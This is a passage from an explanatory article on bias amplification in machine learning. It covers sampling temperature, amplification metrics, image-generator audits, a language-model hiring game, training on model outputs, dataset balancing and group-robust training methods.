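Drawing lots is less accurate, though. The cutoff agrees with the committee 60% of the time. A random draw agrees with the committee when both accept (0.6 × 0.6) or both refuse (0.4 × 0.4), which comes to 52%. Anyone who wants the most right answers therefore has a reason to choose the cutoff, which enlarges the gap.

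Language models usually draw each word at random, but a setting called temperature can make the draw work more like a cutoff. The program divides the log-odds by the temperature before drawing. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so group A's 60% becomes 69%, group B's 40% becomes 31%, and the gap widens from 20 to 38 points. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely answer. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1 after "the carpenter said that", it will write "he" nine times in ten at a temperature of 1 and almost 99 times in 100 at 0.5.

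Evidence about each applicant changes the result if it is accurate enough. Suppose every file also contains a skills test, which 55% of the accepted applicants passed and 55% of the refused applicants failed. A pass multiplies the odds of acceptance by only 1.22, too little to lift a B applicant over the cutoff, so the employer still accepts 100% of group A and 0% of group B. Now suppose the test matches the committee's decision 90% of the time. The test result then decides every case, and the employer accepts 58% of group A and 42% of group B. The gap is 16 points, slightly smaller than in the record, because the test's errors move both acceptance rates towards 50%. The test begins to decide cases when its accuracy passes 60%, which is the accuracy of predicting the committee's decision from the group alone.

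So the same cutoff can enlarge an imbalance or shrink it, depending on how well the model can judge a case without the group.

### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first widely used measure of it. The study used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and who is doing it. In the training photographs, 33% of the people cooking were men. When the trained model labelled new photographs, only 16% of the people it described as cooking were men.

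For each activity, the researchers counted how often the person was a man or a woman in the training labels and in the model's predictions, then measured how much the share of the gender more common in the labels had grown. Across 212 activities, the average increase was 5 percentage points, and it was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had at least 70%. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% in the labels to 12% in the predictions, and their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

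The model chose the activity and the person together, picking the combination with the highest total score. If a photograph leaves it unclear whether the cook is a man or a woman, the association between women and cooking in the training data can lead the model to choose a woman. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's choices across the whole set of new photographs, without changing the trained model itself, so that each activity's gender ratio stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, it raised the share of men from 16% to 20%.

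A second task in the same study, recognising objects and the gender of the people beside them, had a simpler remedy. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the model labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cutoff for "man" until the two figures matched. This reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the original correction had reduced it to 0.021. They changed nothing inside the model, so almost all the measured amplification in this task came from the decision step.

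They also showed that the original measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. The object collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The measure therefore classifies ovens as a male object, although men are less common beside ovens than in the collection as a whole. When the model then associated ovens with women even more strongly, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

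The measure also did not show which prediction was at fault. Men appeared in 70% of the training pictures with keyboards and 83% of the predicted ones. The increase came from mistakes in recognising gender, as the model predicted too many men in pictures of keyboards. It was not guessing keyboards because it saw men, since it predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men.

Wang and Russakovsky's own measure therefore has two versions, one for each direction. The version for a group's effect on a prediction is

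BiasAmp(A→T) = (1 / (|A||T|)) Σ [*y*ₐₜ Δₐₜ + (1 − *y*ₐₜ)(−Δₐₜ)],

where Δₐₜ = P(predicted *t* | group *a*) − P(actual *t* | group *a*).

Here *a* runs over the groups and *t* over the things to predict, with |A| and |T| the number of each. Δ is how much more often the model predicts *t* for a group than *t* appears in that group's labels. *y* is 1 if *a* and *t* occur together in the data more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. The measure counts a rise in predictions of *t* as amplification when *y* is 1, and a fall as amplification when *y* is 0. It then averages over all the pairs. Zero means that the model is as skewed as the data, and a negative value means that it is less skewed. The other version swaps the roles of *a* and *t* and measures how often the model predicts each group, given the true task.

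For the invented applicants, the measure gives these values:

| How the employer decides | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Random draw at temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.09 |
| Cutoff, group only | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Cutoff, with the 90% test | 58% | 42% | −0.02 |

A score of zero doesn't mean a model is unbiased, because a model that perfectly matched tainted arrest records would also score zero. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification reduces a bias only to the level already in the training set. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in the COMPAS risk scores at nearly every cutoff, even though there was a large difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants.

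The measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, and open-ended text has none. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model fill in pronouns and occupations, and scored the same outputs against different references. Amplification in the model's choice of pronoun was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, and −0.125 against American employment statistics. A claim that a model "amplifies stereotypes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference the researchers used.

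### What makes amplification better or worse

With real photographs, it is hard to know how strong a bias is or how easily a model can recognise a group. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by creating artificial groups. They took standard collections of small images, including pictures of clothing and photographs of 100 kinds of object, and randomly labelled half of the classes positive and half negative. Then they inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives, to form one group and left the rest normal to form the other. Inverting an image doesn't change whether it shows a shirt or a shoe, but a network can recognise the inversion with 100% accuracy for the clothing and 96% for the objects.

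The researchers controlled the strength of the bias with a single number, ε. They inverted positive images with a probability of ½ − ε and negative ones with a probability of ½ + ε. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the label. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, and at ε = ½ inversion completely reveals the label. They repeated the main experiments with 20 random assignments so that the result wouldn't depend on one arbitrary choice of positive classes. The repetition matters because, as Wang and Russakovsky had found, two training runs with equal accuracy can differ substantially in bias.

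The networks amplified the bias whenever it was partial. Amplification was zero at ε = 0, where the data had no bias, and generally grew with the bias until the bias was nearly complete. For the clothing images, it disappeared at ε = ½, where the skew can't get any larger. For the object photographs, it peaked earlier and became negative at ε = ½, probably because the network sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

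Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers, and the strength of a penalty that keeps a network's adjustable numbers small. In each case, amplification was lowest somewhere in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. Their explanation is that a small network can't learn what distinguishes the objects, so it relies on the inversion instead. A large one can recognise the objects, but it can also use the inversion to become more certain of its answers, which lowers the loss a little further. The penalty that gave the least amplification (0.00052) was stronger than the one that gave the highest accuracy (0.00019).

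More training data reduced amplification, but only past a certain point. Networks trained on the smallest samples, about a tenth of the images, amplified less than those trained on somewhat more. Hall and colleagues suspect that these networks learned chance patterns in their few examples and missed the real association with inversion, so they couldn't amplify it. Overconfidence, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy, was only weakly linked to amplification. The two rose together in larger networks, but in small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

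At ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. The network quickly became accurate on images whose label matched the usual group, but was at first very inaccurate on the exceptions. A developer who stops training early to save computing time could therefore release a model that amplifies the imbalance more than it would have after further training.

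Hall and colleagues tested the likely reason in two ways. First, they swapped the label and the group, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the kind of object became the group. The label was now easier to recognise than the group, and the early amplification reversed, with predictions less skewed than the data. Second, they blended two photographs into each image, one determining the label and the other the group, and made one clearer by making the other fainter. When the group's photograph was faint, the network reduced the bias. Amplification began to rise once the group's photograph was the clearer of the two, and became positive as that photograph grew clearer still.

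In these experiments, models chose between two labels for small images with made-up groups, and Hall and colleagues say language models need their own tests. But for a given strength of bias, the blending experiment changes only how easy the group is to recognise relative to the label, so it is good evidence that this relative ease affects amplification.

### Why easy features come first

This happens because of how training adjusts a model. In a simplified version of the bird pictures, half the birds are waterbirds and the model has just two inputs. The first, the background, is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the type of bird 95% of the time. The second, the bird's shape, always matches the type of bird, but its values are smaller, at +0.1 for a waterbird and −0.1 for a landbird. The model multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds the results to get the log-odds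 that the bird is a waterbird. Both weights start at zero.

The slope of the loss for each weight depends on the model's errors multiplied by the size of the input, so a faint input produces a gentle slope. The first training step raises the background's weight by 0.45 and the shape's by 0.05. For a waterbird on land, the background then adds −0.45 to the log-odds and the shape adds only +0.005 (0.05 × 0.1), so the model classifies the bird as a landbird.

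After that one step, the model classifies 95% of the pictures correctly. The shape is the better clue, but the background reduces the loss faster. The shape takes about 2,400 steps to outweigh the background, at which point the model gets the other 5% right too. Before that, it calls every bird on water a waterbird, compared with 95% in the data, which is an amplification of 0.05.

Real networks must learn their own features from pixels, so the numbers would differ. The order is the same as in Hall's experiment, where the networks used inversion first and the objects later, when only the exceptions were left to learn.

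### Do image generators amplify?

Image generators don't have to choose the most likely answer. One that sampled perfectly from what it had learned would show female engineers about as often as the matching training pictures do. But several studies reported that generators exaggerate imbalances, and Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.

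Researchers studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also sampled 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. A program classified the people as male or female, and the researchers compared how far each set was from an even split. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images, which looked like strong amplification.

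But about 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did, and captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. In a collection of 80 male and 20 female mechanics, those rates would leave about 56 men and 6 women whose captions don't state their gender. Women would then make up 20% of the whole collection but only 10% of the images captioned with a plain "mechanic". A model that copied its data faithfully would show 10% women when someone asked for "a mechanic", and anyone comparing that with the full collection would wrongly conclude that the model had halved their share.

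When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at captions that did not mention gender, the amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they also chose captions worded like the prompts, it fell to 4.35. This second step also removed differences in meaning. For example, many captions with the word "president" referred to heads of companies and associations, while the prompt mostly produced images of leaders of countries.

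Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the amplification fell to just 0.68 points. This figure slightly understates the problem, because some captions, such as "female mechanic", already specify the gender. For captions that didn't, the amplification was 2.05 points.

Most of the apparent amplification in this model therefore came from a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts. The amplification left unexplained after both corrections varied with the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". People who use these programs encounter the same mismatch. Someone who types "a mechanic" gets a smaller share of women than the training collection contains, even if the model has copied its captions correctly. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to look more like real prompts.

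The way a program draws its pictures can add amplification of its own. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Developers usually strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique called guidance. At each step, the program computes one direction in which to change the picture given the prompt, *s*(*x*; *y*), and another without any prompt, *s*(*x*; ∅). It then exaggerates the difference between them:

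*s̃* = *s*(*x*; *y*) + *w* [*s*(*x*; *y*) − *s*(*x*; ∅)].

The larger the guidance scale *w*, the more closely the picture follows the prompt, and the more it exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from other pictures. Suppose men make up 70% of the training portraits of lawyers and 50% of all portraits. Guidance adds slopes of log-probabilities, so it acts roughly as if it multiplied each group's share of the lawyers by the ratio of that share to the group's share of all portraits, *w* times over. With *w* = 1, the men's weight is 0.7 × 1.4 and the women's is 0.3 × 0.6, which gives 84% men. With *w* = 3, the result is 97% men. Like a low temperature, guidance enlarges an imbalance that the model had learned correctly.

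Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested such settings in *How I Met Your Bias* without retraining the models between comparisons. Some models had been trained on digits whose background colour usually indicated the digit, and one on faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The pictures were less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, taking more steps to draw "a portrait photo of a lawyer" raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%. The pictures' quality score levelled off while that share was still rising, so a developer might reduce the skew slightly by taking fewer steps, with little loss of quality.

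These results make it hard to say what a generator learned, because the same trained model can amplify or reduce a bias depending on its settings. Roos and colleagues suggest that the output produced with very many steps comes closest to what the model learned. They also warn against treating a comparison with real-world statistics as evidence of amplification, because the training pictures may be just as skewed as the outputs.

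The warning applies to most audits of recent generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, the models showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than they appear in the American workforce. Women are 48% of scientists, but between 82% and 99% of the generated scientists were men. Even in occupations historically associated with women, 57.6% of the images showed men. Those occupations should have had too many women if the models simply exaggerated each stereotype, so a general tilt towards men fits the figures better. That tilt could come from the training images, the drawing process, or errors in the program that classified the faces.

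In another audit, two commercial image generators skewed toward opposite genders. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available that January for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Women appeared in 93.7% of Gemini's 1,600 pictures, while men appeared in 70.6% of GPT's. Both models showed white people about 96% of the time. GPT's gender skew changed with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

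Neither company has published its training images, so outsiders can't tell whether these defaults copy an imbalance in the data or exaggerate it. It would be surprising if Google's images were almost all of women and OpenAI's mostly of men, so choices the companies made after collecting the data are a more likely cause of at least part of the difference. Later training can have such effects in language models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that demographic effects on hiring decisions were weak after pre-training and stronger in the finished assistants.

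### A bias with no imbalance behind it

A language model can also become biased while doing a task, even with no imbalance to copy. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The model plays a consultant in a fictional city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job opening, such as doctor or janitor, and chooses among four applicants, one from each group. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

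To measure how far a player sorted the groups into different work, Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. If *p* is the distribution of one group's hires over the four classes, the score is

SI = log₂ 4 − average of H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ.

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread. It is 2 when a group's members are split equally among all four classes and 0 when they all work in one. The segregation score therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0 because ten or so hires per group rarely come out perfectly even.

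People scored 0.84, which is the score if each group has about 76% of its hires in one class and the rest spread evenly. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, which corresponds to about 98% in one class. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without first writing out their reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

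This is learning within a task, because the models' parameters did not change during the game and the record of earlier rounds was part of the text they were continuing. To check whether the bias came from training instead, for example because "Tufa" sounded like a name for doctors, Wu and colleagues played the game 30 times with each model. The group that got the best jobs varied from one game to the next about as much as it did for people, so the early outcomes explain the bias much better than the names do.

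Suppose the model hires a Reku doctor, who succeeds, as nine in ten would. Each success makes hiring another Reku doctor look more sensible, so the model keeps doing it and gets no evidence that the other groups would have done just as well. This doesn't lower its score, because the game rewards successful hires, and any way of hiring earns 36 points on average, whether the city ends up perfectly segregated or integrated.

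Lowering the chance of success to 10% made the models try more groups, and two models then segregated less than random hiring would. With more realistic success rates, which varied by job, the one model the researchers tested went back to segregating. In a similar game about resettling refugees, information about age and education reduced the sorting by ethnic group more than information about hair colour and tattoos did. Asking for fairness had a limited effect. A bonus for variety worked best. It shrank each time the model hired from a group that already had people in that kind of job. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini segregated less than random hiring would.

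In actual hiring, the groups may differ in experience or training, and Wu and colleagues note that enforcing variety can then lower the number of successes. Employers also wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, so a model would get far less feedback than in the game. Still, the result means that even a thorough check of the training data can't rule out a bias that forms later.

### Training on a model's own outputs

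The web now contains a lot of text and images that models produced, and developers also use models to generate training data. A skew in one model's outputs can then enter the next model's training data. Whether the skew grows depends mostly on how the first model turns probabilities into answers.

Suppose a company trains a second hiring model on the first one's decisions, a third on the second's, and so on. If every model samples its answers at a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds of acceptance double each time. Group A's acceptance rate rises from 60% in the original record to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8%, while group B's falls to 0.2%. Each model's probabilities match its training data exactly, so each would pass a check that compared the two. If the models used a 50% cutoff instead of sampling, the whole change would happen in the first generation.

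A temperature of 1 keeps the shares the same on average, but rare answers can still disappear by chance. If an answer has a share of 1% and each model learns from 100 examples generated by the previous one, the answer has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next set. Once it is gone, no later model can learn it from these examples.

Fresh human records limit the increase. If half of each new training set comes from the original committee and half from the previous model at a temperature of 0.5, group A's acceptance rate in the outputs rises to 90% and levels off. If only a quarter comes from the previous model, the rate settles at about 76%, still above the committee's 60%.

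The same arithmetic can also shrink an imbalance. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds halve each time, so 60% becomes 55% and then 53%. If a company has adjusted its model to depart from the data, the next model trained on its output learns that adjustment too. An image generator that learned what "a person" looks like from Gemini's pictures would mostly draw women, and one that learned from GPT's would mostly draw men, regardless of what the original photographs showed.

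## Does balancing the data remove the bias?

Yann LeCun proposed correcting a skewed model by showing it each category equally often during training. If the data are the main cause of bias, this should remove most of it, and sometimes it does.

### Face classifiers before and after an audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph. The usual test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they built their own from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They published the results in *Gender Shades* (2018). In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the companies' programs on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

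| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program got 31.4% of the darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos's got 22.5% wrong, so the improvement at the companies in the first audit was not just industry-wide progress.

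The audits are weaker evidence about what fixed the programs. Microsoft said it had both made its training photographs more varied and improved the classifier, and outsiders could not test the two changes separately. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature, so a later audit is unlikely to settle the question.

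### Changing only the mix

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained the same network on seven sets of close-up skin photographs from a public archive. The share of women in each set was 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. Each set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and the same mix of patients under and over 60. They tested every model on images split equally between the sexes, and repeated the whole procedure with five random draws. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

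The ordinary model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training patients. The gap disappeared at 50%, as LeCun's view predicts, but it was also absent when women made up 75% or 95%. The model therefore did as well on men as on women with only 5% men in the training data, but did worse on women with 25% women. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the networks fit cues specific to men too closely, though they did not isolate such a cue. They also ran no significance tests and did only five runs per mix.

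Balancing the data by age, however, did not remove the bias. The researchers built training sets that skewed young, skewed old, or divided patients equally among five age brackets. Models trained on each set performed best on patients aged 50 or under, even when that group supplied only 5% of the training images. Skewing the set toward older patients narrowed the gap but did not close it. Balancing probably falls short because wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin.

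In other medical studies that Raumanns and colleagues cite, balance in the training data also did not determine whether a model worked equally well for both sexes. Klingenberg and colleagues trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease on equal numbers of men's and women's brain scans, and it did markedly better on women. Sies and colleagues tested a commercial skin-cancer program whose training images came mostly from men, and found no significant gap between the sexes. That program had learned from more than 150,000 images, and the quantity may have made up for the imbalance.

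Balancing works best when the developer knows exactly which feature misleads the model. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that each digit usually had its own colour, then trained classifiers on subsets of 100 to 50,000 images. Some subsets were random, while others either gave more weight to the unusually coloured digits or included equal numbers of usual and unusual ones. Both methods helped, and the gains grew as the share of digits in their usual colour rose from 75% to 95% and 99%.

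When 99% of the digits in a collection of 50,000 have their usual colour, only 500 have an unusual one, but a balanced subset of 10,000 needs 5,000 of them. Wilson and colleagues filled such shortages with altered copies. This is easy with digits, because changing the colour doesn't affect the shape or anything else in the picture, but it is harder with photographs of people.

### What a balanced dataset leaves unbalanced

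In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), the team that had measured amplification in photographs of people cooking tested whether balancing the data would remove it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in one collection of photographs and activities in another. Neither task required the networks to identify anyone's gender. The researchers then removed images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women, and trained the networks again.

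To measure bias, the researchers trained a second program, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the first network's scores for objects or activities. Half the people were men, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained another attacker on the correct labels, with random errors added until the labels were as inaccurate as the network. If the first attacker guesses gender more accurately than the second, random mistakes can't explain the difference.

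| | Objects, full data | Objects, balanced | Activities, full data | Activities, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from the network's scores | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Gender guessed from corrupted labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Difference (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels nearly useless for guessing gender, but the difference did not shrink.

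Wang and colleagues attribute the bias that remains after balancing to features that nobody labelled, such as children in pictures of cooking. In a hypothetical dataset with 100 photographs each of women cooking, men cooking, women doing something else and men doing something else, children might appear in 60, 40, 30 and 10 of them, respectively. Cooking and gender are balanced, but 100 of the 140 photographs with a child show cooking, compared with 100 of the 260 without one. A model that could see only whether a child was present would therefore answer "cooking" whenever there was one. It would give that answer for 45% of the women and 25% of the men, although half of each group is cooking.

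A developer could label the children and balance them too, but other features, such as aprons or the size of the kitchen, would still be unbalanced. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations to equalise, so ten features produce 1,024. Balancing the object collection on gender alone removed 73% of the images, and the network's accuracy score (F1, which runs from 0 to 100) fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

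Another test by the team supports this explanation. They blacked out the whole rectangle around each person and trained the object network on the rest of the image. The attacker still predicted the hidden person's gender correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% when it used labels as inaccurate as the network's predictions.

I would still read the main result with some care, because the two attackers did not get the same kind of information.

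The attacker on the network received graded scores, such as 0.7 for a handbag, while the attacker on the labels received only yes or no. Graded scores carry more information, which could explain part of the difference. In the object collection, balancing also lowered how much the network's scores revealed, from 70.5% to 63.2%, reducing the bias that came from the labels but not the rest.

Wang and colleagues had more success changing the training. They added a critic, a small network trained to predict gender from the main network's internal numbers, and trained the main network both to recognise objects and to make the critic fail. On the full data, this cut the difference from 9.9 to 4.6 points for objects and from 20.5 to 6.6 for activities, but lowered F1 by one to two points. Raumanns and colleagues tried a similar method on skin lesions, but it removed the gap between the sexes only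 when most of the training patients were women.

### One model for two groups

Equal numbers can also fail to remove bias for a reason unrelated to hidden features. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses this failure in ridge regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The theory covers two groups, whose correct weights may differ.

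A developer can train one shared model, *f*, or a separate model for each group, *f*₁ and *f*₂. Let R₁ and R₂ be a model's expected squared error on each group, measured against the true rule. Then

ODD = |R₂(*f*) − R₁(*f*)|, EDD = |R₂(*f*₂) − R₁(*f*₁)|, ADD = ODD / EDD.

The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap in error between the groups under the shared model. The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap between the separate models, which shows how much harder one group is to learn by itself. Amplification here means an ADD above 1, where sharing a model widens the gap. Zhao and colleagues measured a different quantity, the skew in a model's answers.

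A small example shows how ADD can exceed 1 with equal groups. Suppose there is one input, and the right answer is the input itself for group 1 and twice the input for group 2. Group 1's inputs vary more, with a variance of 4 against 1. With plenty of data, separate models would find the weights 1 and 2 almost exactly, and the gap between their errors would be close to zero. A shared model has to settle on a single weight *w*, and with equal groups and no penalty it minimises

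½ · 4(*w* − 1)² + ½ · (*w* − 2)².

The minimum is at 1.2, much closer to group 1's rule, because a wrong weight produces a larger error when the inputs are large. The error is 0.16 for group 1 and 0.64 for group 2. Equalising the errors in this case requires an unequal dataset, with two examples from group 2 for every one from group 1. The weight then moves to 1.33 and both errors become 0.44, slightly above the earlier average of 0.40.

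Model size also matters. Errors tend to peak when a model has about as many adjustable numbers as training examples, because it can only just fit every example, including the noise, and needs extreme weights to do so. With 10,000 examples split equally between two groups, a shared model reaches that point at 10,000 adjustable numbers and each separate model at 5,000. If the inputs also outnumber the examples, ADD peaks at 10,000 adjustable numbers and drops below 1 at 5,000, where the separate models' errors peak.

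Regularisation (the penalty λ) and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown far, also change the ratio. Subramonian and colleagues treat the two as roughly equivalent, with λ equal to 1 divided by the training time. A strong penalty or a short run gives an ADD of about 1, but only because a model with all its weights near zero makes the same useless predictions whether or not the groups share it. As the penalty weakens or training continues, ADD rises above 1 in models with more adjustable numbers than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the two counts are close, ADD first falls and then rises, so there may be a best time to stop. Hall and colleagues found amplification strongest early in training, but they measured skewed predictions, whereas this theory concerns gaps in error.

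Training one network on both groups can also reduce the gap in errors between them. In a test with an ordinary image network, Subramonian and colleagues coloured digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green ones'. When each colour had its own network, the error gap was large because the green network was trained on much worse labels. The gap was small when one network was trained on both colours, since the shapes it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

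The theory proves less about real networks than about the general principle, because its model is linear and its formulas assume roughly bell-shaped data and very many inputs and examples. To apply it, a developer would have to estimate how much each group's inputs and labels vary, which is hardest for small groups. ADD can also be very large when the shared model's gap is tiny, if the separate models' gap is even smaller.

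### Correcting the training

Most developers can't collect thousands of new examples, so they change how they train on the ones they have. The bird pictures, which include 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land, illustrate what the main methods do.

Reweighting gives the four groups equal influence by multiplying the loss on each picture by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. The weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Balanced subsampling instead discards pictures until each group has 56, which leaves 224 of the original 4,795.

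Reweighting can fail in large networks because they can memorise the rare pictures. Once a network gives the right answer for a rare picture a probability of 0.999, the loss on that picture is about 0.001, and multiplying it by the weight of 21.4 gives only 0.02. Training then barely changes the network, even if it would misclassify a new picture of a waterbird on land.

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, adjusts the group weights during training to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses. At each step, the program computes every group's loss, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the model using the new weights. In the example with one input, this procedure would arrive at 1.33 without anyone working out the two-to-one ratio. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed this version, combine it with strong regularisation or early stopping to prevent memorising. They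 can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, where the developer chooses *C*. With *C* = 1, that adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the landbirds on land.

Another method, deep feature reweighting, takes less computation. The developer trains a network as usual, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on a small set with equally sized groups. The idea is that the network has already learned to detect both beaks and water, but its last layer relies too much on the water. The balanced set should consist of pictures that were not used in the first round of training.

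Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the last two methods under harsh conditions. Most of their training sets had 800 images, and the smallest groups had eight. They applied both methods to networks that were already biased and refitted the last layer on images from the original training set, which probably made both methods look worse than they would in normal use. They compared both with a newer method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the right answer has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

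The table gives accuracy in the worst group, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Task (misleading feature) | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Worst-group training | Altered images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
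| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Growth stage of a follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Refitting the last layer did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. No other task had more than eight images in its smallest group. On most of the other tasks, the network already classified all 32 refitting images correctly, so there was little loss to reduce. The altered images gave the most consistent gains, but the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data. A developer with this problem would not have such a model and would need a human expert instead. Bender also helped invent the altered-image method.

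### Groups that nobody has labelled

Reweighting, subsampling, worst-group training and refitting all require someone to label each example's group. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels automatically, with a program that maps which parts of each image influenced the network's answer and then clusters similar maps. The program worked well for the plain squares. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the images it put into one of the small groups belonged there. For blond hair, it produced nothing usable and tended to sort the portraits by background colour instead of sex.

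Wrong group labels can make a correction harmful. In a version of the cancer task with a single small group, worst-group training raised the lowest group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with correct labels, but lowered it to 38.6% with the automatic ones. Choosing among corrected models was also difficult because most of the small groups had two images in the validation set, so a model's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

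A developer may also label the known groups perfectly but leave out a group that matters. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that worst-group training over known groups gives no guarantee for a group left off the list. Suppose ordinary training produces a model with losses of 0.40 and 0.20 on two known groups and 0.30 on an unlisted group. Another model has losses of 0.30 and 0.25 on the known groups and 0.60 on the unlisted one. Worst-group training would select the second model because its largest loss on a known group is 0.30 rather than 0.40.

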